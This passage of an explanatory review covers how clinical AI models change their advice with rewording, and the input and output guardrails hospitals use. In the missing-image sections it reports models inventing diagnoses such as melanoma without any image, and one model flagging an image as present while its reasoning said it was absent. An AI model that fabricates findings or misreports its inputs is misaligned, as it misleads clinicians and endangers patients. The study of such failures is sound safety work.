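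Giving the rewritten messages to doctors as well is one way to tell justified changes in a model's advice from unjustified ones. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, did this with ten physicians and five models: GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and the medical model MedGemma-27B. The full benchmark has 1,954 cases, or 6,232 texts including the rewrites. Three physicians answered each text in a subset of 2,454, which covered 671 cases.

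The cases came from the Reddit forum, questions to cancer doctors, a test of clinical reasoning, and a set of exam and dermatology cases. GPT-4o swapped or removed the patient's gender in all four sources. It added colourful or uncertain language only to the Reddit posts and the cancer questions, which are in the patient's voice. These language changes were milder than in 2025, adding at most one or two words per sentence, such as "really" or "maybe". Doctors and models answered the same three yes-or-no questions as before. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

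The correct answer for each case was the majority vote of the three physicians who read the original. GPT-4o got 91.7% of the original cases right, and individual physicians got 90.5%. Qwen and Llama scored just below 90%, DeepSeek 78.1% and MedGemma 74.2%. Most cases had the same correct answer, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored about 84 to 86%, well above DeepSeek and MedGemma.

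The effect of tone is easiest to see in the Reddit posts, where the original and rewritten texts cover nearly the same cases.

| Accuracy on Reddit posts | Original | Colourful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
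| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

GPT-4o did better than the physicians on the original posts and worse on both rewrites. The physicians' answers also changed, but by less than this table suggests. Each physician who read an original helped decide its correct answer, which raises the physicians' score on the originals but not on the rewrites. The models didn't have this advantage, so the real gap between them and the physicians is probably larger than it looks.

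Changes to the patient's gender affected the models unevenly. Across all sources, accuracy fell by about 2.2 percentage points for both the physicians and Llama, 3.3 for MedGemma, 3.4 for GPT-4o, 10.4 for Qwen and 15.0 for DeepSeek. The claim that language models are more sensitive to gender than doctors are is too broad, because it clearly holds for only two of these five models.

### Cases where the doctors' answer stayed the same

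Some of the models' changes could be justified, since the physicians changed some answers too. The researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same for the original and the rewrite. This excluded 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. The table shows the change in accuracy on the remaining cases, in percentage points, averaged over the four rewrites.

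| | Average | Visit | Test or referral | Manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma | −1.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −3.7 |
| Llama | −3.5 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Qwen | −13.0 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek | −14.2 | −22.5 | −19.5 | −0.7 |

(The summary in *Sense and Sensitivity* gives DeepSeek's fall on visits as 12.5 points, but the detailed results average 22.5, which is also the only value that fits the overall 14.2.)

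This comparison answers much of the objection that a rewrite may alter the clinical meaning. The researchers can check whether the new wording gave physicians a reason to decide differently, rather than judging for themselves that "really" or "maybe" makes no difference. If it did not, the new wording is unlikely to justify a model's change to a wrong answer.

Chance differences between runs can't explain the larger falls either. They would make some answers better and others worse, leaving average accuracy about the same, but the larger falls were 13 or 14 points over hundreds of cases. The smaller falls are less certain, but they are consistent. Llama's accuracy fell in all twelve combinations of rewrite and question, and GPT-4o's fell in eleven.

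The 0.8-point change for physicians is weaker evidence of their stability than it seems, because the researchers chose cases in which the physicians' majority stayed the same, which partly ensured a small change. The results on all cases are a better guide to how stable doctors are. The main finding from the chosen cases is the models' falls.

The physicians' answers may also look more stable than they would in practice, because anyone who recognised a case may have repeated an earlier answer. Each Reddit and cancer case had five versions with three readings each. That makes 15 readings by ten physicians, so some must have seen a case at least twice, although the paper says no physician saw two versions of the same case.

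The same yes or no from physicians also doesn't prove that two messages mean the same thing, as the researchers acknowledge. A rewrite might make a doctor slightly less sure about a visit without changing the decision. That same shift in meaning could justifiably change the answer of a model that was already close to its threshold. This is more plausible for GPT-4o than for Qwen. On the Reddit and cancer messages, changes of tone lowered GPT-4o's score by about 9 points across all cases, but only about 5 points in cases where the physicians' answer didn't change. Qwen's score fell by about 15 points in both.

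### More care or less?

The two studies report errors in different directions. In *The Medium is the Message*, rewriting patients' messages led to more wrong advice to stay at home. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting often made this worse. Both results can be true because the first counts only changes towards less care, and the studies used different models and different ways of asking for answers.

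In *Sense and Sensitivity*, less certain wording led models to recommend more care in one case and less in another. In the first, a patient had stomach pain after a "somewhat spicy" lunch, and all five models agreed with the physicians that no test was necessary. When the message was changed to describe the lunch as "possibly spicy" and the patient sounded less sure of the symptoms, all five recommended a test or other resource. In the second, a cancer patient had found it difficult and painful to swallow for a week. The uncertain version mainly added the words "some" and "likely", yet four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and a test. The majority of physicians recommended both, whichever version they read.

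A hospital therefore can't correct for wording by making a model more cautious with every patient. That might help the patient who can't swallow, but it would send more people with ordinary stomach pain for tests.

### Typing errors and missing words

The most reassuring results come from Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. They altered the input text by adding typing errors, replacing words with others that sound alike, or deleting words, each at three strengths. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT (an older medical text model) on judging the sentiment of tweets and sorting medical abstracts by type of disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about a medical note.

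Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 results. Each experiment appears three or four times in that total, once for each measure of performance. Counting each experiment only once gives almost the same share, 40 of 72.

| Change to the text | Improved or stable | Fell by 5 to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 15 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 0 |
| Words that sound alike | 17 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 0 |
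| Deleted words | 8 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

Deleting words did the most harm, but it also removes information, so a worse answer does not show instability if the missing word is the name of the disease. The typing errors are better evidence of instability, because even the mildest level, which targeted 10% of characters, was heavier than the 3% in the 2025 study.

As with the image models, the score can stay about the same even when individual answers change. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean better answers. One abstract about gallbladder cancer was officially labelled "digestive system disease", but the model called it a neoplasm, meaning a tumour. That answer was sensible but counted as wrong. When the researchers garbled words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model chose the official label and its score went up.

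Joshi and colleagues measured how well models classify texts and answer questions about medical notes. Their results are consistent with the 2025 finding that typing errors change advice less than colourful language does, but they do not show that the advice is stable, because the researchers did not ask the models what a patient should do.

### Rewording the instructions

Clinical staff and software developers write the instructions that go with a patient's description, and changing those instructions can also change a model's answer, even when the description stays the same. In *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, Harada (2026) tested 21 versions of these instructions on six invented emergencies, such as pneumonia developing into sepsis. Each case unfolded in three stages, and at each one, each model gave probabilities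 for ten diagnoses and eight actions, including antibiotics, oxygen and a move to intensive care. The three models, DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B, are small enough to run on a hospital's own computer.

To compare two lists of probabilities, P and Q, Harada used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ:

distance = √(½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

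The recommended actions moved further than the diagnoses for every model and every general set of instructions that Harada tried. The average distance was 0.16 to 0.36 for actions and 0.10 to 0.26 for diagnoses. In the last stage, the model's top action differed from the one it gave under the neutral instructions in 25% to 58% of comparisons. A model can therefore be fairly consistent in its diagnoses but much less consistent in the actions it recommends.

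These percentages include all three sources of change. Harada did not subtract the difference between identical runs, although the low temperature of 0.2 should have limited it. Some of the new instructions also asked for something different, such as a doctor telling the model to avoid missing a severe illness, which should make it lean towards more treatment. But sometimes the largest effect came from wording that gave no reason to treat the patient differently: a request for a shorter answer for DeepSeek in two of three settings, and a polite phrase for gpt-oss in one setting.

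Instability can also build up over a conversation, because the model's earlier answers become part of its later input. Under the standard instructions, Gemma's top action changed in 4% of comparisons at the first stage, 21% at the second and 39% at the third. The other models' top actions changed often from the first stage. DeepSeek's rate was 50% at the first stage, 81% at the second and 47% at the third.

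With instructions designed to make the answers more stable, Gemma's switch rate in the last stage fell from 39% to 25%, but DeepSeek's rose from 47% to 53%. Gemma's figures are also hard to interpret, because by that stage the action it named as its top choice was the one it gave the highest probability only about 40% of the time. Harada did not assess whether any of the actions were right, so a switch could have been an improvement.

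### Testing the next model

The five models in *Sense and Sensitivity* date from 2024 and 2025, and they differ so much that their average is of little use for predicting how a newer one will behave. A hospital has to test the version it plans to use, and test it again after an update. The physicians' answers can be reused because they don't depend on the model. Anyone who has them can run a new model several times on each original message and each rewrite to measure how much its advice varies by chance, then use the physicians' answers to see which of the remaining changes a doctor would have made too.

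## What can be checked before an input reaches the model?

A hospital usually cannot change a model it has bought, but it can check each input before the model uses it. The simplest input guardrails take only a few lines of code and test whether a value is present, has the right unit and is possible in a living patient. It is harder to judge whether an image is good enough to read, or whether a patient resembles those in the training data. Filters on what people type into a chatbot are also input guardrails.

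### One creatinine result

Suppose a British laboratory measures a patient's creatinine at 88 µmol/L, and a clerk copies the number into a system that expects mg/dL. The true value is about 1.0 mg/dL (1 mg/dL is 88.4 µmol/L), which is normal for most adults. The record now shows 88 mg/dL, although even patients with kidney failure seldom exceed 20. Under the rule for acute kidney injury, the patient's creatinine would appear to have risen to 88 times its baseline.

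A presence check passes the entry because the field has a value. A unit check compares the entry's unit with the unit the model expects. If the clerk typed only the number and the form added "mg/dL", the units match and the error also passes this check. The unit check would catch the error if the laboratory's own unit were sent with the result. A range check with limits of 0.2 and 20 mg/dL rejects the entry.

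How well a range check catches unit errors depends on the conversion factor. Suppose the check accepts values from a to b, and the error multiplies the true value by k. The wrong entry passes if

k × true value ≤ b

so only true values between a and b/k get through. If k is larger than b/a, none do. The same reasoning works in reverse for errors that divide the true value. The limits in this table are only illustrative.

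| Error | Effect on the value | Accepted range | True values that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine in µmol/L, read as mg/dL | × 88.4 | 0.2–20 mg/dL | 0.20–0.23 mg/dL |
| Glucose in mmol/L, read as mg/dL | ÷ 18 | 20–1,000 mg/dL | 360–1,000 mg/dL |
| Adult weight in pounds, read as kg | × 2.2 | 30–300 kg | 30–136 kg |

The check catches nearly every creatinine error and almost no weight errors. The glucose errors it misses are the most dangerous. If a blood sugar of 25 mmol/L (450 mg/dL) is recorded as 25 mg/dL, a dangerously high level looks dangerously low, and the patient could be given sugar, which would raise it further.

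The software also needs a rule for what to do with a rejected value. Dividing 88 by 88.4 restores the right creatinine here. But a clerk who leaves the decimal point out of 8.8 mg/dL also enters 88, and the same correction would then show a normal result for a patient with severe kidney failure. Treating the value as missing, as eCARTv5 does with impossible values, avoids this mistake, but the model then scores the patient without a creatinine result. Asking the laboratory takes longer, but it is the only one of these options that recovers the right number in both cases.

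Software can also compare a value with the patient's earlier ones. This would catch a weight that goes from 70 to 154 kg overnight, and perhaps a pulse of 95 mistyped as 59. But a creatinine that doubles overnight may mean a typing error or a failing kidney, so the software should keep the value and flag it for someone to confirm.

### When the image never arrives

Many programs stop with an error if an image is missing. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, may answer anyway. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked such models about images in 20 subject areas without attaching any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

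The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer. A failed upload could therefore send a healthy patient for urgent care.

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied what determines the diagnosis a model invents when the image is missing. He told three models that one image was attached, attached none, and asked for a diagnosis. He either gave the patient's age, sex and race or left out all three. With three kinds of image, 13 versions of the patient and 100 repeats of each combination, he made 11,700 calls across the three models. The models answered in a fixed format that other software could read, with a diagnosis field they could leave empty.

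*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that the models invented a diagnosis 18% of the time. The rate varied widely between models. Vohra's rates for each patient group suggest that GPT-5.4 produced about nine in ten of the invented diagnoses, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined to give one. Claude Opus 4.7 declined for most patients, but when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", it named melanoma in 94 of 100 calls. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", it declined all 100 times, so a hospital that had tested Claude only with the word "lesion" would have missed the problem. The same change made little difference to GPT-5.4, which named one harmless growth for a 65-year-old woman in 62 calls with "mole" and 65 with "lesion".

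Asking the model whether it has an image is not a reliable check. The fixed format included a field for this, and Claude marked an image as present in all 100 melanoma calls. Yet in 62 of the 94 answers that gave a diagnosis, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing. Software that read only the diagnosis field would have forwarded a melanoma diagnosis in such cases, even though an auditor would have counted a refusal from the reasoning alone.

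Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the problem either. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. They then trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark. Many of the questions could evidently be answered from their wording alone. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image, because a model whose answers hardly change is not using the image.

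Software outside the model can count the attached images before it sends the request. Vohra's follow-up study, *Absent-Byte Diagnoses*, suggests how much this would help. Five models filled in a diagnosis in 617 (20.6%) of 3,000 calls that falsely indicated an image was attached, according to Distractify's press profile *Siddharth Vohra*. In 114 of those answers, the model also wrote in another field that diagnosis was impossible. None of the 19,350 calls that openly disclosed the missing image produced a diagnosis. The profile is a weaker source than the study itself, but its 20.6% rate is close to the 18% in *Hearsay*.

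The models are part of the problem, although the profile attributes it only to the false claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same false claim in *Hearsay* and almost always declined. The result still supports a simple remedy. When software finds no image, it can add a note to the message that the image is missing, or not send the message.

Vohra proposes a stricter version, in which the software keeps its own record of the task and its images. The software compares the finished request with this record before sending it, and again before releasing a diagnosis. In a test, three implementations let through all 1,118 valid requests and blocked all 5,047 faulty ones. The test covered only the kinds of fault that the researchers had specified, and a hospital's software may produce others.

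### Blank, covered and mismatched images

A check that only confirms an image file is present will pass a blank picture. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model received 60 questions from an Italian state examination, each with a blank picture in place of the real one. Its output mentioned the blank picture in 35 cases, but it declined to answer in only four to six. Software can detect a blank picture by measuring the variation in pixel values, which is zero when the picture is completely uniform.

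That test fails if only the important part of the picture is missing. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin images. The model still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

An image can also belong to the wrong patient. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models detect that an image does not match the clinical text. Claude 3.5 did best, detecting 35.0% of the mismatches, while GPT-4o detected 8.8%. Yet in examples from *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-4o was the only model that consistently declined to answer when the image was missing. A model that detects a missing image may therefore still fail to detect a mismatched one.

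Newer models may do better, but a hospital does not have to rely on them for this. Scanner files normally include the patient's number, the type of scan and the part of the body, and software can compare these details with the request. The comparison fails if these details are wrong, for example because a radiographer selected the wrong patient before scanning.

### Refusing poor photographs

In April 2018, the FDA approved IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to diagnose diabetic retinopathy without a clinician. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate algorithm that checks the photographs before the diagnostic algorithm uses them. It checks their focus, colour balance and exposure, and whether they show the right area of the retina.

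The operator takes two pictures of each eye, and within seconds the software accepts or rejects the set. After three rejections, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. If the last set also fails, the software reports "insufficient quality" and gives no diagnosis.

Staff at ten American primary care practices ran IDx-DR in the trial. They had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Specialists separately graded better photographs of 852 patients. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of them (96.1%) and rejected the staff's photographs of the other 33.

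Because the operators could keep trying, few patients ended up without a result. Of the patients who got a result, 64.7% passed on the first attempt and 23.6% needed the drops. Five in six of the latter group passed on the next attempt. Counting every attempt, including six for each refused patient, the software rejected about half of all sets.

Ten of the 33 refused patients had more than mild retinopathy, which the system is meant to detect. The trial's main accuracy figures exclude them, but how they affect the programme depends on what the clinic does with them next.

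| What happens to the 33 refused patients | Patients with disease who get a referral | Patients without disease who avoid one |
|---|---|---|
| The count leaves them out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| All of them see an eye specialist | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
| Nobody follows them up | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |

The extra work also falls unevenly, because patients with cataracts, which cloud the lens, needed more attempts.

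Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the diagnostic algorithm is also more robust to small changes in the image, because it has separate, overlapping detectors for different signs of disease. The trial did not test this, because the operators stopped once they had an acceptable set of images. A second acceptable set from each patient would have shown how often the diagnosis changed.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google's retinopathy system in Thailand by observing and interviewing nurses at eleven clinics. They found that the system needed better images than the clinics could always provide with their limited resources. Fudzilla (2020), a technology news site, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and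 lost time retaking or editing rejected images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere. This frustrated the nurses most when they thought the image showed no disease, although Beede and colleagues note that nurses varied in how well they could judge the images.

Google's quality check may not have been stricter than IDx-DR's, which needs four good pictures at once. If each picture fails independently 15% of the time, 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%, of the sets fail, which is close to the share that failed in the American trial. The larger difference may be what happened after a rejection. The trial allowed six attempts and provided eye drops, which a nurse with a long queue would struggle to match.

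Thailand's national screening programme made an ungradable image a reason for referral, along with signs of disease and poor eyesight. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) were referred for one of these reasons. This policy protects patients whose retinas the software cannot read, but it requires more specialist appointments.

A quality check can reduce such referrals if it explains how to fix the picture. One program checks skin photographs that patients take at home and reports blur or poor lighting as the reason for a rejection, so the patient knows what to change.

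### Measuring how unusual an input is

A record can pass every range check and still contain a combination of values that no patient in the training data had. Out-of-distribution detection scores how unusual each input is compared with the training data, and rejects any input whose score is above a cut-off.

The earlier pair of haemoglobin and haematocrit, with its usual ratio of one to three, makes a simple example. Suppose that in the training data the gap

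g = haematocrit − 3 × haemoglobin

follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (invented figures). The clerk in that example entered a haematocrit of 39 instead of 36, for a patient whose haemoglobin was 12. Both 12 and 39 are common values, so a range check passes them. The gap is now 3, and a gap at least that large occurs in only 0.27% of correct records.

Developers have to decide how large a gap to accept. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records contain an error of 3. The error adds to each patient's natural gap, so the total isn't always exactly 3.

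| Reject the record if the gap exceeds | Errors caught, out of 100 | Correct records rejected, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 450 |
| 2.5 | 69 | 123 |
| 3 | 50 | 27 |

At a cut-off of 2, about five in six rejected records are correct. Raising the cut-off to 3 rejects far fewer correct records but misses half of the errors.

For many inputs at once, a common score is the Mahalanobis distance D:

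D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of input values, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and which values rise and fall together. Other methods estimate how densely the training data cover the region around x, or measure the distance from x to the nearest training examples. For images, developers often measure the distance between features inside a neural network, because the distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to what two pictures have in common.

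A single score for a whole record can miss an error in one value. If n inputs jointly follow a normal distribution, D² has a mean of n and a standard deviation of √(2n). With 97 inputs, as in eCARTv5, the mean is 97 and the standard deviation is about 14. The haematocrit error adds only about 9 if the other inputs carry no further information about it. If each check rejects 1% of correct records, a check on the gap alone would catch this error about 66% of the time, compared with about 5% for a check on all 97 inputs. Developers who know of a relationship between two measurements should therefore check it directly. The overall score is more useful for detecting unusual inputs that nobody anticipated.

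For a vision-language model, the check can also score how well the image fits the question. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a model received an unrelated picture with a question about opacities near the right kidney, and answered that the opacities appeared to be calcifications. The detector combined several scores with a vision-language model's judgement of whether the image was relevant. That judgement was wrong, but the combined check still rejected the picture and returned a refusal. This example does not show how often the method works.

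An unusual input can be correct. People with some inherited blood disorders have an unusual ratio of haematocrit to haemoglobin, and a pulse of 180 may be rare in the training data because few patients are that ill. If the software rejects such a record without telling anyone, the patients who most need attention may be overlooked, so rejected records should go to a person. The model can still give a wrong answer for a record that passes. Refusing to answer when the model's confidence is low is a separate check on the output.

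### Small changes to normal inputs

A small change can flip a model's answer and still pass all of these checks. In the earlier example of a linear score, moving every pixel by one grey level raised the probability of disease from 0.50 to 0.81. The altered image is present, has the right size and contains only permitted pixel values. Its focus and exposure are almost unchanged. If each pixel varies across the training images with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the detector treats pixels as independent, the change adds about 58 to D², which already varies with a standard deviation of about 549 for images of this size.

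A better detector might pick up this change, because neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be similar and speckled changes break that pattern. Ma and colleagues found that simple detectors using the network's internal features could identify their attacks on medical images. Such detectors may be worth having where people have a motive to cheat. But an attacker who knows how the detector works can search for a change that causes errors in both the model and the detector.

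Ordinary perturbations are harder to catch because the changed input is often as normal as the original. If the clerk had entered a haematocrit of 38 instead of 36, the gap would have been 2, which is within a cut-off of 2.5. The most fragile of the three models in the earlier haematocrit example would still have lowered the patient's probability from 0.50 to 0.12.

The same is true of the woman on the ward, who took 22 breaths a minute. If the nurse had counted 21, no input check could have rejected the miscount without also rejecting correct counts from the many patients who do take 21 breaths a minute.

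## What limits can be put on a model's output?

An output guardrail acts after the model has run, so it can limit the damage from an input error that input checks would miss, such as a miscounted breath. Its options depend on the type of output. Software can reduce a dose that is too high, but with a yes-or-no answer it can only accept it, block it or refer it for review.

### Clamping a dose

Suppose a learned model controls the pump rate of a drug that raises blood pressure, and proposes a new rate every five minutes. The hospital sets a lower limit L and an upper limit U. If the model proposes a rate m, the software replaces it with

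c = min(U, max(L, m))

Engineers call this clamping. A proposal between the limits stays as it is, and any other proposal moves to the nearer limit. The hospital can also set a limit Δ on how far the rate may change in one step:

new rate = min(previous rate + Δ, max(previous rate − Δ, c))

For example, a patient's pump might be limited to rates between 0 and 20 mL/hour and to changes of at most 2 mL/hour per step. It is currently running at 6 mL/hour. In the first case below, a false blood pressure reading causes the model to propose 30 mL/hour for a single step. In the second, the patient's blood pressure really falls, and the model correctly proposes 14 mL/hour.

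| Step | False reading: model proposes | Pump gives | Real fall: model proposes | Pump gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 |

With the clamp alone, the pump would have run at 20 mL/hour for five minutes after the false reading. The limit on change keeps the rate at 8, but it makes the patient who needs 14 wait an extra 15 minutes. If the model kept outputting 30, the rate would reach 20 at the seventh step, so staff would have half an hour to notice.

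The clamp guarantees that the rate never leaves the range from 0 to 20, whatever the model does. If the right rate lies in that range, clamping cannot increase the error, and the error that remains is at most 20. Clamping also never magnifies the effect of a small input change. For any two proposals a and b,

|clamp(a) − clamp(b)| ≤ |a − b|, and never more than U − L

A hospital can rely on this without understanding the model at all, which makes clamping attractive for opaque models.

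These limits don't make the dose correct. If a patient needs 4 mL/hour and the model keeps proposing 18, the clamp does nothing because 18 is within the limits. If another patient needs 24, the clamp prevents the correct dose. Narrower limits would rule out more wrong doses, but also more correct ones.

Clamping cannot help with a yes-or-no output, because both answers are within the limits and any error is the largest possible. Clamping the probability behind the answer doesn't help either. With a cut-off of 0.50, limits of 0.05 and 0.95 change no decisions, and limits that are both above or both below 0.50 give every patient the same answer.

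### Infusion pumps and their drug libraries

Hospitals have long used such limits on infusion pumps, although a nurse rather than a model usually proposes the rate. A "smart" pump has a drug library listing the permitted rates for each drug and ward. As *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* explains, staff can override a soft limit by confirming the dose, but not a hard one. Some pumps also warn when a new rate differs from the current one by more than a set percentage.

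Rothschild and colleagues tested these pumps in *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps to Improve Medication Safety in Critically Ill Patients* (2005). Heart-surgery patients were treated with the same pumps throughout, but the alerts were on in some periods and off in others. The researchers found no measurable reduction in serious medication errors with the alerts on. Staff often bypassed the library or overrode its alerts, which may explain part of this result.

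Limits also miss errors that leave the dose plausible. The ECLIPSE protocol cites a survey in which Husch and colleagues found a wrong rate in 37 infusions (8%) and a wrong drug in 14 (3%) at a hospital with ordinary pumps. They estimated that smart pumps without a link to other systems would have prevented only one of these errors. A pump that holds only the library has no record of the doctor's order, so it cannot detect a rate that is twice the ordered rate but still within the limits.

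Other results are more favourable. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a two-year intensive care study in which smart pumps reportedly prevented 1,136 errors, 74 of them among the most severe. But a count of intercepted errors has no comparison group, and staff might have caught some of those errors without the pumps. According to *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control*, wrong-rate errors fell from 5.1% to 2.2% after an intervention at hospitals where nearly all staff already used smart pumps, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

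*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of figures on overrides. It covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Souza, Mourad and their colleagues all work for Baxter, a medical device company.

| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Alerts that staff overrode | Share of all "good catches" |
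|---|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large change in rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |
| Hard limit | 2.5 | not possible | 68.0% |

A "good catch" is an alert after which staff reprogrammed the pump. Hard limits appear to account for most good catches, but this is partly because Souza and colleagues counted every hard-limit alert as one. The records do not show whether the original dose would have harmed anyone.

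Staff can bypass even a hard limit by leaving the library and programming the pump by hand. They did this for about 4% of all infusions in the study. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports a figure of 11 to 16%, and staff explained that the library lacked many of the fluids they were using.

### Limits in automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts a pump. Injected insulin takes about an hour to have its greatest effect, so a controller that reacts only to the latest reading can give several doses before the first one has worked. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety layer outside the controller that prevents this overreaction by limiting the insulin on board, which is the insulin still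 active in the body.

*Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* gives one such limit as an equation. The software first calculates how much insulin would bring glucose down to the target:

insulin required = (glucose − target) / correction factor

The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. If the requirement exceeds the insulin on board, the most the pump may give is

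required − on board + basal dose

where the basal dose is the patient's usual background amount. Otherwise the pump may give only the basal dose. During the day, a second limit caps each dose at four times the basal dose.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 120, the correction factor is 50 and the basal dose is 0.08 units per step (invented figures). The patient needs 2 units of insulin to reach the target and already has 1.5 on board. The first limit allows the remaining 0.5 units plus the basal dose, or 0.58 units. The second limit allows 0.32 units, so the dose is capped at 0.32.

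Suppose the sensor is wrong and the true glucose is 120. The patient needs no extra insulin, so the first limit should allow only 0.08 units, but it allows 0.58 because it uses the same false reading as the controller. The second limit does not use the reading, so it still holds the dose at 0.32 units. A guardrail that shares an input with the model can fail when the model does, so it helps to have at least one limit that does not depend on that input.

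Other systems limit the insulin on board differently. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* multiplies each proposed dose by a factor between 0 and 1. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* uses a learned model to choose mealtime doses, but an outer layer can raise the target glucose so that the controller suspends insulin. Both reduce the insulin that reaches the patient without changing the controller.

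A mealtime dose shows how much harm can fit inside a limit. In the prototype *AIDCare*, software estimates the carbohydrates in a meal from a picture, the patient confirms the estimate, and a formula turns it into a dose:

dose = min(maximum, max(0, carbohydrates / carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) / correction factor − insulin on board))

Suppose the patient's glucose is on target, there is no insulin on board, and one unit covers 10 g of carbohydrates. A 60 g meal needs 6 units. If the software estimates 160 g and the patient doesn't notice, the formula gives 16 units. A 10-unit maximum limits the dose, but the patient still gets 4 units too many. At a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, those 4 units could lower glucose by 200 mg/dL, which would be very dangerous for someone who started at 110.

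### When the limit changes every dose

*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned model of glucose with the two limits described above, a clamp and a maximum change per step. When Zhang and colleagues tested the system on ten simulated patients, the safety layer altered every proposed dose, by an average of 1.665 units. They suggest that the limits were too tight, the proposals were poor, or both. In either case, the layer helped determine every dose instead of only correcting rare errors.

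The simulated patients spent an average of 3.8% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL. The worst-off fifth averaged 11.0%, rising to 37.4% when 5% of sensor readings were missing. The safety layer enforced its limits throughout. Zhang and colleagues write that the method guarantees that doses stay within the limits, "not a safe glucose outcome".

Two features of the limits may matter. First, they were the same for all patients, although sensitivity to insulin varies widely. The maximum dose was 10 units per five-minute step, or 120 units an hour, which is too high to protect anyone by itself. Second, the limit on change applies to decreases as well as increases. If the last dose was 2 units and the largest allowed change is 0.5, the pump must give 1.5 units even when the controller's output is zero. An insulin system can avoid this by limiting only increases, so that the pump can always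 stop at once.

### Defining unsafe doses for the AI Clinician

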